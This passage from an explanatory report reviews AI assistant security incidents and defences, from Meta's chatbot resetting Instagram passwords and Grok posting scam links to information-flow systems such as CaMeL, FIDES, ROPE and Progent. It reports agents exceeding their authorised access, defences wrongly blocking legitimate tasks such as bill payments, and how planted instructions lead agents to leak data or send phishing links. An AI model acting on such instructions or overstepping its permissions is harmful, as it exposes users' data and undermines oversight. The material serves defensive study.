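Reports conflict on the last row. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta, claimed to have lost a protected secondary account. But Meta told Nebraska that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers behind the video also admitted that their method failed on protected accounts, even though they had reason to exaggerate its success. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* carries a correction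 saying that attackers could trigger resets on protected accounts but could not take them over.

Meta is therefore probably right about this flaw. Wong may have lost her account some other way, since The Decoder mentions a second trick circulating at the time that used Facebook's recovery process. Meta's count of victims cannot settle the question because it includes only accounts without two-factor authentication.

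### Six weeks, and up to 20,225 accounts

Meta's notice to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), dates the abuse from 17 April to 31 May 2026. Telegram users had discussed the method since March, so the abuse may have begun earlier. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives a total of 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) puts it at "at least" 20,225. But Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those people may have reset their own passwords, and the overall total is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

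The total of 20,225 victims probably includes people outside the United States, though it is unclear whether it is a worldwide figure. If victims were spread evenly across the country, the numbers for Maine and Nebraska would imply about 6,000 to 7,000 nationwide.

An intruder could read the owner's direct messages, date of birth and contact details, and sometimes get into linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta did not know what, if anything, the intruders had read.

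Meta turned the tool off on 31 May, the day it says it discovered the flaw, and cancelled unused reset links, although The Decoder dates an emergency repair to 29 May. On 1 June a Meta spokesman announced that the issue was resolved, but the tool had only been turned off. In its letter of 5 June, Meta still promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool, and on 12 June it notified users that it had fixed the bug. In the meantime, some users reported new takeovers, and hackers claimed that Meta had only removed a button while the service behind it still responded to requests. Meta's letter lists the vulnerable code among the things removed, which contradicts the hackers' claim.

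### A confused deputy without a stranger's text

The recovery system was a confused deputy. It had the authority to reset other people's passwords, much as Hardy's compiler had the authority to overwrite the billing file, and it used that authority for someone with no right to the account. This was not indirect prompt injection, because the attacker typed his request directly to the assistant, so training a model to distrust web pages and emails would have made no difference.

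In *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, experts called the attack prompt injection. Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but the videos fit its explanation fairly well. The attacker asked for something that the system should have refused to anyone, and he did not have to talk the model out of a rule to get it. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls", which is a fair description whichever component failed.

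A fixed check in ordinary software would have stopped the attack. Before sending a code or link, the software would compare the destination address with the one on file and refuse if they differed, even if an attacker had persuaded the model to make the request. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original address or to a device the owner has already verified.

Some honest users have lost both their old mailbox and their phone. They need account recovery most, but a check that always requires one or the other locks them out permanently. In these cases, a company could send a warning to the old address and wait several days before changing anything, which would give the real owner time to object. This would be much slower than the assistant Meta had advertised as typically answering in under five seconds.

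Replacing the assistant with human support staff would not by itself solve the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* assumes that a human agent would have verified the caller, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk support staff into handing over accounts. An assistant makes a successful trick easier to repeat. If Meta's total is correct, the attackers took an average of about 450 accounts a day.

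### Scam links in Grok's replies

X allows only text, images and video in promoted posts, which keeps advertisers from paying to spread malicious links. In September 2025 Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio, described a way around this rule that he called "Grokking". The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reports that scammers promoted video posts with adult content as bait. They put the link in a small "From:" field below the video, which X did not scan. A second account then replied to the post and asked Grok where the video came from, according to ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links*. Grok read the field and posted the address as a clickable link. Many links led to phishing pages or software that steals data.

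Unlike the scammers' own post, Grok's reply could place a working link under an advertisement, and it carried the name of the platform's assistant. A reader who would ignore a link from an unknown account may trust one from Grok, especially when it answers what looks like another reader's question. X also seems to have trusted Grok's account. Tal described it as "system-trusted", according to Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, and argued that a mention by Grok also improved the linked site's standing with search engines.

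The link reached its audience through the advertisement, because Grok's reply appeared underneath it. Tal put the audience of such posts at between 100,000 and more than five million impressions. An impression is one display of a post, so these figures do not show how many people clicked or lost money. One question from a scammer on X produced a link for everyone who scrolled past the advertisement, whereas in the second version of the Slack AI attack, the phishing link appeared only to the person who had asked the question.

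The scheme needed no planted instruction, because the scammer asked a question and Grok answered it correctly from the text of the post. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have given the same answer. The attack also took no private data, so blocking the ways data can leave would not have prevented it. X restricted what advertisers could publish, but Grok could publish the forbidden part for them. X could close the gap by scanning the "From:" field and by applying to Grok's replies the same link checks that it applies to posts by strangers. The second measure is more general because it would still work if scammers moved the link to another field that Grok reads.

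### What end-to-end encryption protects

Grok works in public, but people also want help with private conversations. WhatsApp protects these with end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone encrypts each message so that only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. Messages pass through the company's servers, but neither a dishonest employee nor an intruder on the servers can read them there. As with Signal, the phones still hold the messages in readable form.

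An assistant needs the decrypted text of a chat to summarize it. If its model runs on the phone, the text can stay on the device, and Splunk, a security software company owned by Cisco, accepts that such an assistant could still count as part of the trusted endpoint. But phones cannot run the largest models, so many assistants send the decrypted text to a server, which gives the provider the messages that encryption was supposed to keep from it. Drawing on the paper *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), Splunk says that messaging companies must either redefine what an endpoint is or extend the encryption to cover the AI processing.

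### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta chose to extend the protection. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that summarizes unread messages and suggests wording on Meta's servers, supposedly without giving Meta access to the text. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the computer's operator cannot read its memory. A request goes through these stages:

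1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose app it is.
2. The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
3. The phone sets up an encrypted session with the sealed environment. The hardware supplies a signed report on the software it is running, a procedure known as remote attestation.
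4. The phone sends the messages, encrypted with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed environment hold.
5. The model writes the summary and returns it, and the system deletes the messages from memory.

Another company, Cloudflare, keeps a log of the approved software and of fingerprints of the prompts that the model receives. If Meta replaced the approved software with a version that copied messages, the signed report should not match any entry in the log.

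The relay makes it hard for an insider to single out one person's requests and route them to a compromised machine. It offers less anonymity inside the sealed environment, since a batch of family messages often reveals whose family it is. The secrecy of the text therefore depends mainly on the sealed environment and the attestation.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the summarization service. The work took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, and NCC Group judged the privacy protection strong but warned of critical dependencies and remaining points of attack. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings.

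The second audit was more troubling. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, of which eight were of high severity and twelve merely informational. Several broke the system's central promise. The blogger zabuqasem, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, summarizes four of the serious ones:

- The hardware measured the software for its signed report, but the machine loaded some settings afterwards. An insider could have used those settings to add his own code without changing the report.
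- The report also left out the tables that tell an operating system which devices are attached. A malicious operator could have invented a device and used it to read the sealed memory.
- The system accepted the patch level that the firmware reported instead of checking it against a certificate from AMD, which makes the processor.
- The phone did not include a fresh random number in its request, so it could not tell a new report from an old one. Someone who stole a session key once could have impersonated the sealed environment indefinitely.

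None of these flaws required breaking the encryption. In each case, the phone would have received a satisfactory report even though the machine it described was unsafe.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, and concludes that trusted hardware is no "silver bullet". CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that Meta resolved "most" of the 28 issues before launch. Both statements can be true if the unresolved issues were minor. To its credit, Meta paid for the audits, and the results are public. Still, eight serious flaws in a system that specialists designed for this one purpose suggest that such systems are hard to get right, and an audit covers only the version the auditors saw.

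Beebom's *WhatsApp Private Processing* objects on principle that Meta has added a third layer of access beyond the sender and the receiver. Splunk likewise holds that even a secure, isolated server compromises the classic model of end-to-end encryption, because the message has passed through a system that is not its recipient. Meta answers that nobody at the company can read the text. If the isolation works, users lose little in practice, but to get a summary they must trust AMD's hardware, Meta's server software and the procedure for checking both, in addition to the encryption and the two phones.

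Private Processing also does not protect against planted instructions. A sealed environment keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but the model inside still reads whatever people have sent. A stranger could try to distort a WhatsApp user's message summary by sending her instructions, for instance to leave out somebody else's warning. As long as the model can only return text to her phone, the worst result should be a misleading summary. An assistant that could also send messages or open links would need defences beyond sealed hardware.

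### Other people in the chat

One participant in a conversation can share it with an assistant without the others' consent. Splunk gives the example of a group discussing a confidential product plan, in which one member's assistant sends the whole group's messages to an outside company's model. The other members may have chosen an encrypted app to prevent this, and they may never learn that it happened.

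Such exposure is likely in large groups. If each member of a group of 20 independently has a 10% chance of using an assistant on the chat, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The true figure could be lower because members of a group tend to have similar habits, but one careful member can do little to change it.

Encryption has never stopped a chat member from forwarding a message or photographing the screen. But people usually forward messages deliberately and one at a time, while an assistant that summarizes unread chats takes in everything, including messages its user has not read. Splunk asks companies to give users real opt-in control and to show when AI is at work. However, a user can opt in without the consent of the people who wrote to her. In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that applies to a whole chat and, among other things,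 stops members from using its messages for AI features. The setting cannot stop an agent in the phone's operating system from reading the screen.

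## Tracking where data came from and where it may go, 2023–2026

Some designers assume that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction despite training and filters, so they use ordinary software to limit the harm. That software must track who could have written each piece of data and who may read it.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into three parts:

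- A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees text from strangers.
- A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and passes them around under names.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text of the email to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2 and displays it to the user on the privileged model's command. If the email contains an instruction to delete her mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything. The instruction never reaches the privileged model, which does have that tool, because it receives only the names of the two variables.

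The privileged model sometimes needs information about the email. Willison allows the controller to pass on an answer from a fixed list of categories, because software can check that the answer is on the list.

He called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets a stranger's text through to the privileged model removes the protection. The user still reads what the quarantined model writes, so a planted instruction could make that model give her a scrambled copy of her private data and ask her to paste it into a website.

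Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another flaw in the split, which protected the choice of action but not the data that the action used. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, as planned.

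### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

The DeepMind researchers published their own system, CaMeL, in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, had also led the work on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

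1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has a second model find the address and sends the reminder there.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. For every value, it records which other values went into it, and attaches tags that state its source and who may read it.
3. The reading model receives the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter marks this address as derived from the email.
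4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching email is always allowed, but sending it requires a trusted recipient.
5. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, CaMeL can ask her to approve it.

The planning model finishes the program before the system opens the email, so an instruction in the email cannot add a step. The check in step 4 covers the address, which the dual-model design left unprotected. CaMeL's tags are called capabilities. They record facts about a value, and a separate policy determines what those facts permit, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant permission themselves.

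The reading model's task is easier, so the model can be smaller and might run on the user's own device. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see the user's mail.

### The rules for combining labels

Microsoft's researchers gave this kind of tracking a formal treatment and built their own system, FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value a set of permitted readers, R, and a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted. When software or a model computes a new value from several inputs, the labels combine as follows:

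- **Readers:** R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ. Only people who may read every input may read the result.
- **Trust:** the result is untrusted if any input is untrusted.
- **Sending:** the software allows a message with reader set R to go to a set of recipients D only if D ⊆ R, so that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Another policy covers actions with consequences, such as sending mail or moving money. Its strict form requires the decision to act and every detail of the action to be trusted. Under that rule, an assistant could never send anyone a summary of a web page, so a looser form requires only the decision and the recipient to be trusted and allows untrusted text in the body of the message.

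Suppose Ana tells her assistant to send the report to the address in Bob's email, with a short note answering his questions. Ana, Bob and Carol may read the report. Bob sent the email to Ana, so those two may read it. The software treats the body of any email as untrusted.

| Value | Computed from | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | – | Ana, Bob, Carol | Yes |
| Bob's email | – | Ana, Bob | No |
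| Recipient's address | Bob's email | Ana, Bob | No |
| Report with note | Report and Bob's email | {Ana, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Ana, Bob} = {Ana, Bob} | No |

If an attacker has inserted her own address into the text, the sending rule stops the message because she is not in {Ana, Bob}. The trust policy would stop it too, because the address came from an untrusted email.

Bob's real address passes the sending rule if it matches the one the software has on record for him. But it fails the trust policy, as the attacker's address does, because the label records only where an address came from and both came from the body of an email. The software therefore has to ask Ana, who may recognise the right address.

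An honest request can also fail the sending rule. If only Ana and Carol had been permitted to read the report, the intersection would have been {Ana}, which excludes Bob. Such failures are common, since people often send a document because the recipient does not have it yet.

A company can enforce either rule alone. With only the sending rule, a planted instruction can still trigger a message, but only to people who were already allowed to read its contents. With only the trust policy, Ana can share the report with anyone whose address she types herself, and Costa and colleagues argue that the software can assume she meant to.

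### How FIDES keeps the planner useful

A model's answer may draw on anything in its context window, so the cautious choice is to give the answer the combined labels of everything there. But once an ordinary agent has read a single untrusted email, everything it proposes is labeled untrusted, and the strict policy prevents it from sending messages for the rest of the task.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planning model when that data would make its labels more restrictive, whereas Willison's design hides all outside text. If the dates in a list of emails are trusted but the subjects and bodies are not, the FIDES planning model receives the dates, with variable names in place of the rest. It can pass these variables to a tool or have a separate reading model process them.

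Some tasks cannot be planned without looking at the data. A user might ask the assistant to read her last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. FIDES can use software to restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no. The planning model sees this answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the meeting details, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

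An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still change an answer from no to yes. Costa and colleagues limit this influence by counting how much information an answer can carry, which is one bit for yes or no. Ten such answers together could select among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action, so a policy that allows one answer should not automatically allow many.

Researchers have also tried to make the labels more precise. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks how untrusted data influences both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. More precise labels would let assistants do more tasks. But if the software has to estimate which text influenced a model, a wrong estimate could remove a warning that the cautious rule would have kept.

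### Six patterns for narrower assistants

Developers can also manage with much less machinery if they accept a less flexible agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask which more limited agents would be useful and safe. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

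| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
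| Dual model | One model plans and another reads | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as which records the software looks up |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, and the assistant commits to a plan before reading her calendar. An instruction in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a second email, but it can still alter the schedule that the boss receives.

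Map-reduce is stricter. When an assistant collects this month's invoices for the accounts department, one model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but the file cannot make the assistant fetch other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have done the same by submitting a real invoice.

Context minimization addresses a different threat, an attack in the user's own prompt. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to grant a large discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the prompt, so the model that writes the quote never receives the instruction. Deleting the prompt could also help a user who has unknowingly pasted a stranger's instructions into it.

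Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimization for a customer-service chatbot. An assistant for mail and calendars has to handle strangers' text in more ways, so they suggest planning first, splitting the work between two models, or having the model write a program.

### The cost in completed tasks

This isolation reduces how much an agent gets done. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The CaMeL figures come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who quote the developers' published results because they could not fully reproduce them. The rows for FIDES and its baseline are simple averages of the four settings that Costa and colleagues report.

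| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| No defence (Costa and colleagues) | 84.3% | 72.0% | 152 attacks |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 41.9% | 39.2% | None |
| FIDES with label checks | 50.0% | 50.2% | None |

Both systems stopped the attacks, but the agent could no longer complete roughly a third or more of its tasks. Comparing the last two rows shows that checking labels is enough for security, and that FIDES raises task completion by about eight percentage points by hiding data selectively. Without label checks, FIDES still let 21 attacks through, because the planning model could open a variable, read the planted instruction and act on it.

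Some failures in FIDES were intended. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to look at data before it can choose its actions. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or read untrusted data it did not need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better and raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%. Better models should therefore avoid some of these failures.

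The figure of zero successful attacks against FIDES means that no attack broke its policy. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. Across all their tests, the rejected cases included attacks that the system had blocked, but also actions that the policy allowed, such as a Slack message without a link. The figure therefore depends on how strict the policy is.

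Isolation also takes time and computing power, because each question to a reading model adds another turn to the task. Costa and colleagues did not try to make FIDES efficient, but they suggest sending several questions at once.

A simpler defence, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitizer, did better on the same benchmark, with 74% of the tasks completed and no successful attacks. But on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16% of attacks still succeeded against it. The sanitizer's design does not rule out text crafted to get past it, whereas CaMeL's interpreter checks a recipient regardless of what the text says.

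### ROPE checks where a value came from

Ana had to approve Bob's address because the software treated all email alike. But a mail service can often authenticate the account that sent a message. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to avoid some of these approval requests.

Before anyone uses the assistant, its developers make a table of every tool that changes something or sends data out. They mark each tool's sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, and choose a default rule for where each may come from. ROPE then handles a request as follows:

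1. A model called the router reads the request and some facts about the user's account, but no outside text. It adjusts the default rules to the task and lists the sources that the user named.
2. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads. It can trust the user's request, authenticated messages from a source she named, and her own records, such as a bank's log of her payments.
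3. Before a tool changes anything, the software checks that each sensitive value covered by a rule about origins appears, character for character, in a source the rule accepts.

Ana named Bob in her request. If the mail service confirms that the message came from Bob's account, the address in it passes without her approval. An attacker can sign an email "Bob", but it will carry the attacker's authenticated sender address. Only whole values match, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not permit evil.com.

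ROPE labels an authenticated message as a whole, so if Bob forwards a stranger's text, it would apparently treat an address in that text as Bob's. Its rules also cover where a value came from, not who may read a document, so they would not detect that Bob was never supposed to see the report.

Unlike CaMeL, ROPE does not fix the agent's steps in advance. This matters on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose 60 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Ma and colleagues obtained these results:

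| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

DRIFT works out the expected actions from the user's request and has a model judge any departures from them. PFI defends against planted instructions by hiding untrusted data from the planner, but in one task this caused a leak with no attacker involved. The user wanted the agent to send her keys to Alice, whose address was in her inbox. PFI hid the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys to it.

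The attack success rate against ROPE stayed between 0.2% and 0.3% with three other models. Ma and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly rewrites each attack to get past the defence in use. This raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with one model, but made almost no difference against ROPE. Rewording an attack can change what the agent attempts, but it can't change whether a given address appears in a trusted source.

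ROPE's five developers produced these results, and three of them also helped create AgentDyn. CaMeL's score of zero is weak evidence of its value for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, since it completed about half of those in AgentDojo.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE in three of AgentDojo's four settings, omitting the office workspace. Their counts of tasks and failures imply that ROPE completed about 63% of tasks when there was no attack, averaged over several models, and that about 4% of attacks succeeded. In a separate test in the same settings, the attacks were spread over several emails, files and calendar entries, and none succeeded.

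ROPE still refuses legitimate requests when the correct value has no trusted source. One user asked the agent to visit her electricity company's website and pay her bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and nothing authenticated the bill's author, so ROPE blocked the payment. It would have blocked a forged account number for the same reason. Of the 96 unattacked tasks that failed after ROPE refused, 83 failed because the correct value had no trusted source.

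### Who writes the labels and policies

The guarantees hold only if somebody has labelled the data correctly and written sensible policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users would have to specify and maintain these policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permission system. Ordinary users would probably accept whatever policies the vendor chose, or approve every request without reading it.

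AgentDojo doesn't label its data as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do the same because it doesn't know where future attacks will appear. If it marks a source as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write there, the software will follow its rules and label the attacker's text as trusted.

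Reader sets have a similar weakness. FIDES can use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, and a company could take a file's readers from its access control list. But if that list gave access to people who shouldn't have it, the label would include them too.

A model can write some of the rules, as ROPE's router does, but the quality of the model matters. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ma and colleagues used as the router, relaxed two of the default rules over the 60 AgentDyn tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, relaxed 67 in the same role, and successful attacks rose from 0.3% to 5.8%.

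Developers can prevent the router from relaxing any default. This reduced successful attacks to zero with every router, but the agent completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks with the cheaper ones. A company that wants both security and a useful assistant may therefore have to pay for a strong router model on every request, even if a small model does the rest of the work.

### False content and revealing choices

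FIDES tracks where data came from but does not check whether it is true, so if the reading model writes a misleading summary, FIDES will still deliver it to the right person. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the reading model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could refuse all untrusted text, but then the assistant could not summarize mail for anyone else.

An attacker can also influence data that is labeled trusted. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password, without breaking any rule. But the bank guarantees only that it recorded the amount correctly, and anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount.

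The 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE show what remains once an attacker can no longer choose a recipient:

- In 23 cases, the agent's reply to the user recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. ROPE checks tool calls, and a reply is not one.
- In 21, the harm was in a message to a legitimate recipient. In one, the user asked the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, and text in the article made it send her a phishing link too.
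- In seven, the request left a sensitive detail entirely to text that the attacker could write.

None of these contradicts Ma and colleagues' proof that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches a detail protected by a rule about origins. The proof also assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly and that the developers' table lists every dangerous tool. A false refund total of the kind Zhang and colleagues tested might also pass, because an amount the agent calculates need not appear in any source.

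The labels also miss information that leaks through the assistant's choices. Suppose a user asks her assistant to read a confidential plan, then open one public web page if the plan mentions redundancies and another if it does not. Neither address contains any text from the plan, but anyone who can see which page the assistant opened learns whether the plan mentions redundancies. Timing can reveal information in the same way.

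Under the stronger guarantee, which security researchers call non-interference, private data has no effect on anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading something private. FIDES guarantees only that the private text itself does not reach the wrong reader. Direct leaks of text are the more urgent problem for most users, but a determined attacker can still learn a secret from enough of an agent's small choices, as in the ZombieAgent attack, which selected one prepared address per character.

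### Use in products

Microsoft has moved FIDES from research into a product for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release on 20 May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The software labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Developers can add label checks without writing their own interpreter. The release does not mean that Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way, and Cato's researchers were still getting data out of Copilot that summer.

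Microsoft has also described prototypes that add such tracking to agents built on GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and on the Model Context Protocol. One of its scenarios is the attack on GitHub's connector, in which a stranger files a public issue report instructing a coding assistant to copy information from a private repository into a comment. The sending rule would block this because anyone can read a comment on a public project, including people who aren't allowed to read the private repository.

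Google restricts agents in Chrome by website, not by individual data value. When a task requires access to a mailbox, these restrictions cannot distinguish a legitimate recipient's address from an attacker's within it.

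## Limiting permissions, exits and unattended actions, 2025–2026

A company that buys an assistant can rarely make it track where every piece of data came from, because the developer has to build that in. But the company can limit what the assistant may open, where it may send data and which actions must wait for a person's approval, all without a better model. These limits also have to hold when an agent oversteps without an outside attacker's involvement. Developers reported in 2026 that agents had exceeded their authorised access in this way, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test.

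### Permissions for a single task

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. An administrator can set a payroll program's permissions once because it does the same job every month, but an assistant might summarise emails at nine o'clock and pay an invoice at ten. If its permissions always cover both tasks, an instruction hidden in one of the emails can trigger a payment.

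The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing. The company grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions again. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and can use it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

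The simplest limit is a read-only token. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send any, and without that permission a planted instruction can't make it email a price list to a stranger. But an assistant with read-only access can still leak data. In most of the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT, the assistant only had to read something private and then load an image or open a web address, and mailbox permissions don't control either of those last two actions.

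Services can also make tokens expire sooner. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, which a service issues only when the agent needs them. The intruders in the Drift breach used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that expired within minutes would have been little use to them unless they could obtain new ones. Short lifetimes don't stop a planted instruction, because it takes effect while the agent holds a valid token.

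The agencies also want software to check permissions for every action. In another of their examples, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who later takes over one of its components can use the stored approvals to access customers' accounts.

Each agent should also have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and services should refuse unregistered agents. Many assistants work under the user's account, so when an employee's assistant opens a file, the logs show that the employee opened it. With separate identities, a company can tell the two apart and switch off an agent without locking out the employee.

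However, giving an agent a separate identity can create a new confused deputy. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. Someone outside the IT department asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". That person is not allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

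One remedy is to allow an action only if it passes three tests:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Applying the first test would have preserved the firewall logs. The third test is the hardest to apply because someone has to work out what each task needs.

### Progent's rules for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model writes these permissions and ordinary software enforces them. Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict its inputs, for example by allowing Slack messages to one person only. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

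In the researchers' example, a user asks her agent to carry out a to-do list in one of her emails:

1. From her request alone, the model writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of her recent emails, posted to her own Slack account. The model proposes three more permissions: reading recent emails, looking up her Slack details and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
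3. The agent looks up her Slack name, and the model narrows the last permission to messages to that name. Progent applies this change automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing such an email, Progent again asks for approval, which the approver can refuse.
5. The agent posts the summary.

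Progent uses an SMT solver, not the model, to check whether a policy change would expand the agent's permissions. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Progent applies a new policy automatically only if the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one would allow. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow between approvals, even if a planted instruction misleads the model.

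Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the policies:

| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On Agent Security Bench, automatically written policies reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. With these policies, the agent completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks as it did without a defence. With CaMeL and FIDES, which track data through the assistant, it completed fewer tasks, by roughly a third or more.

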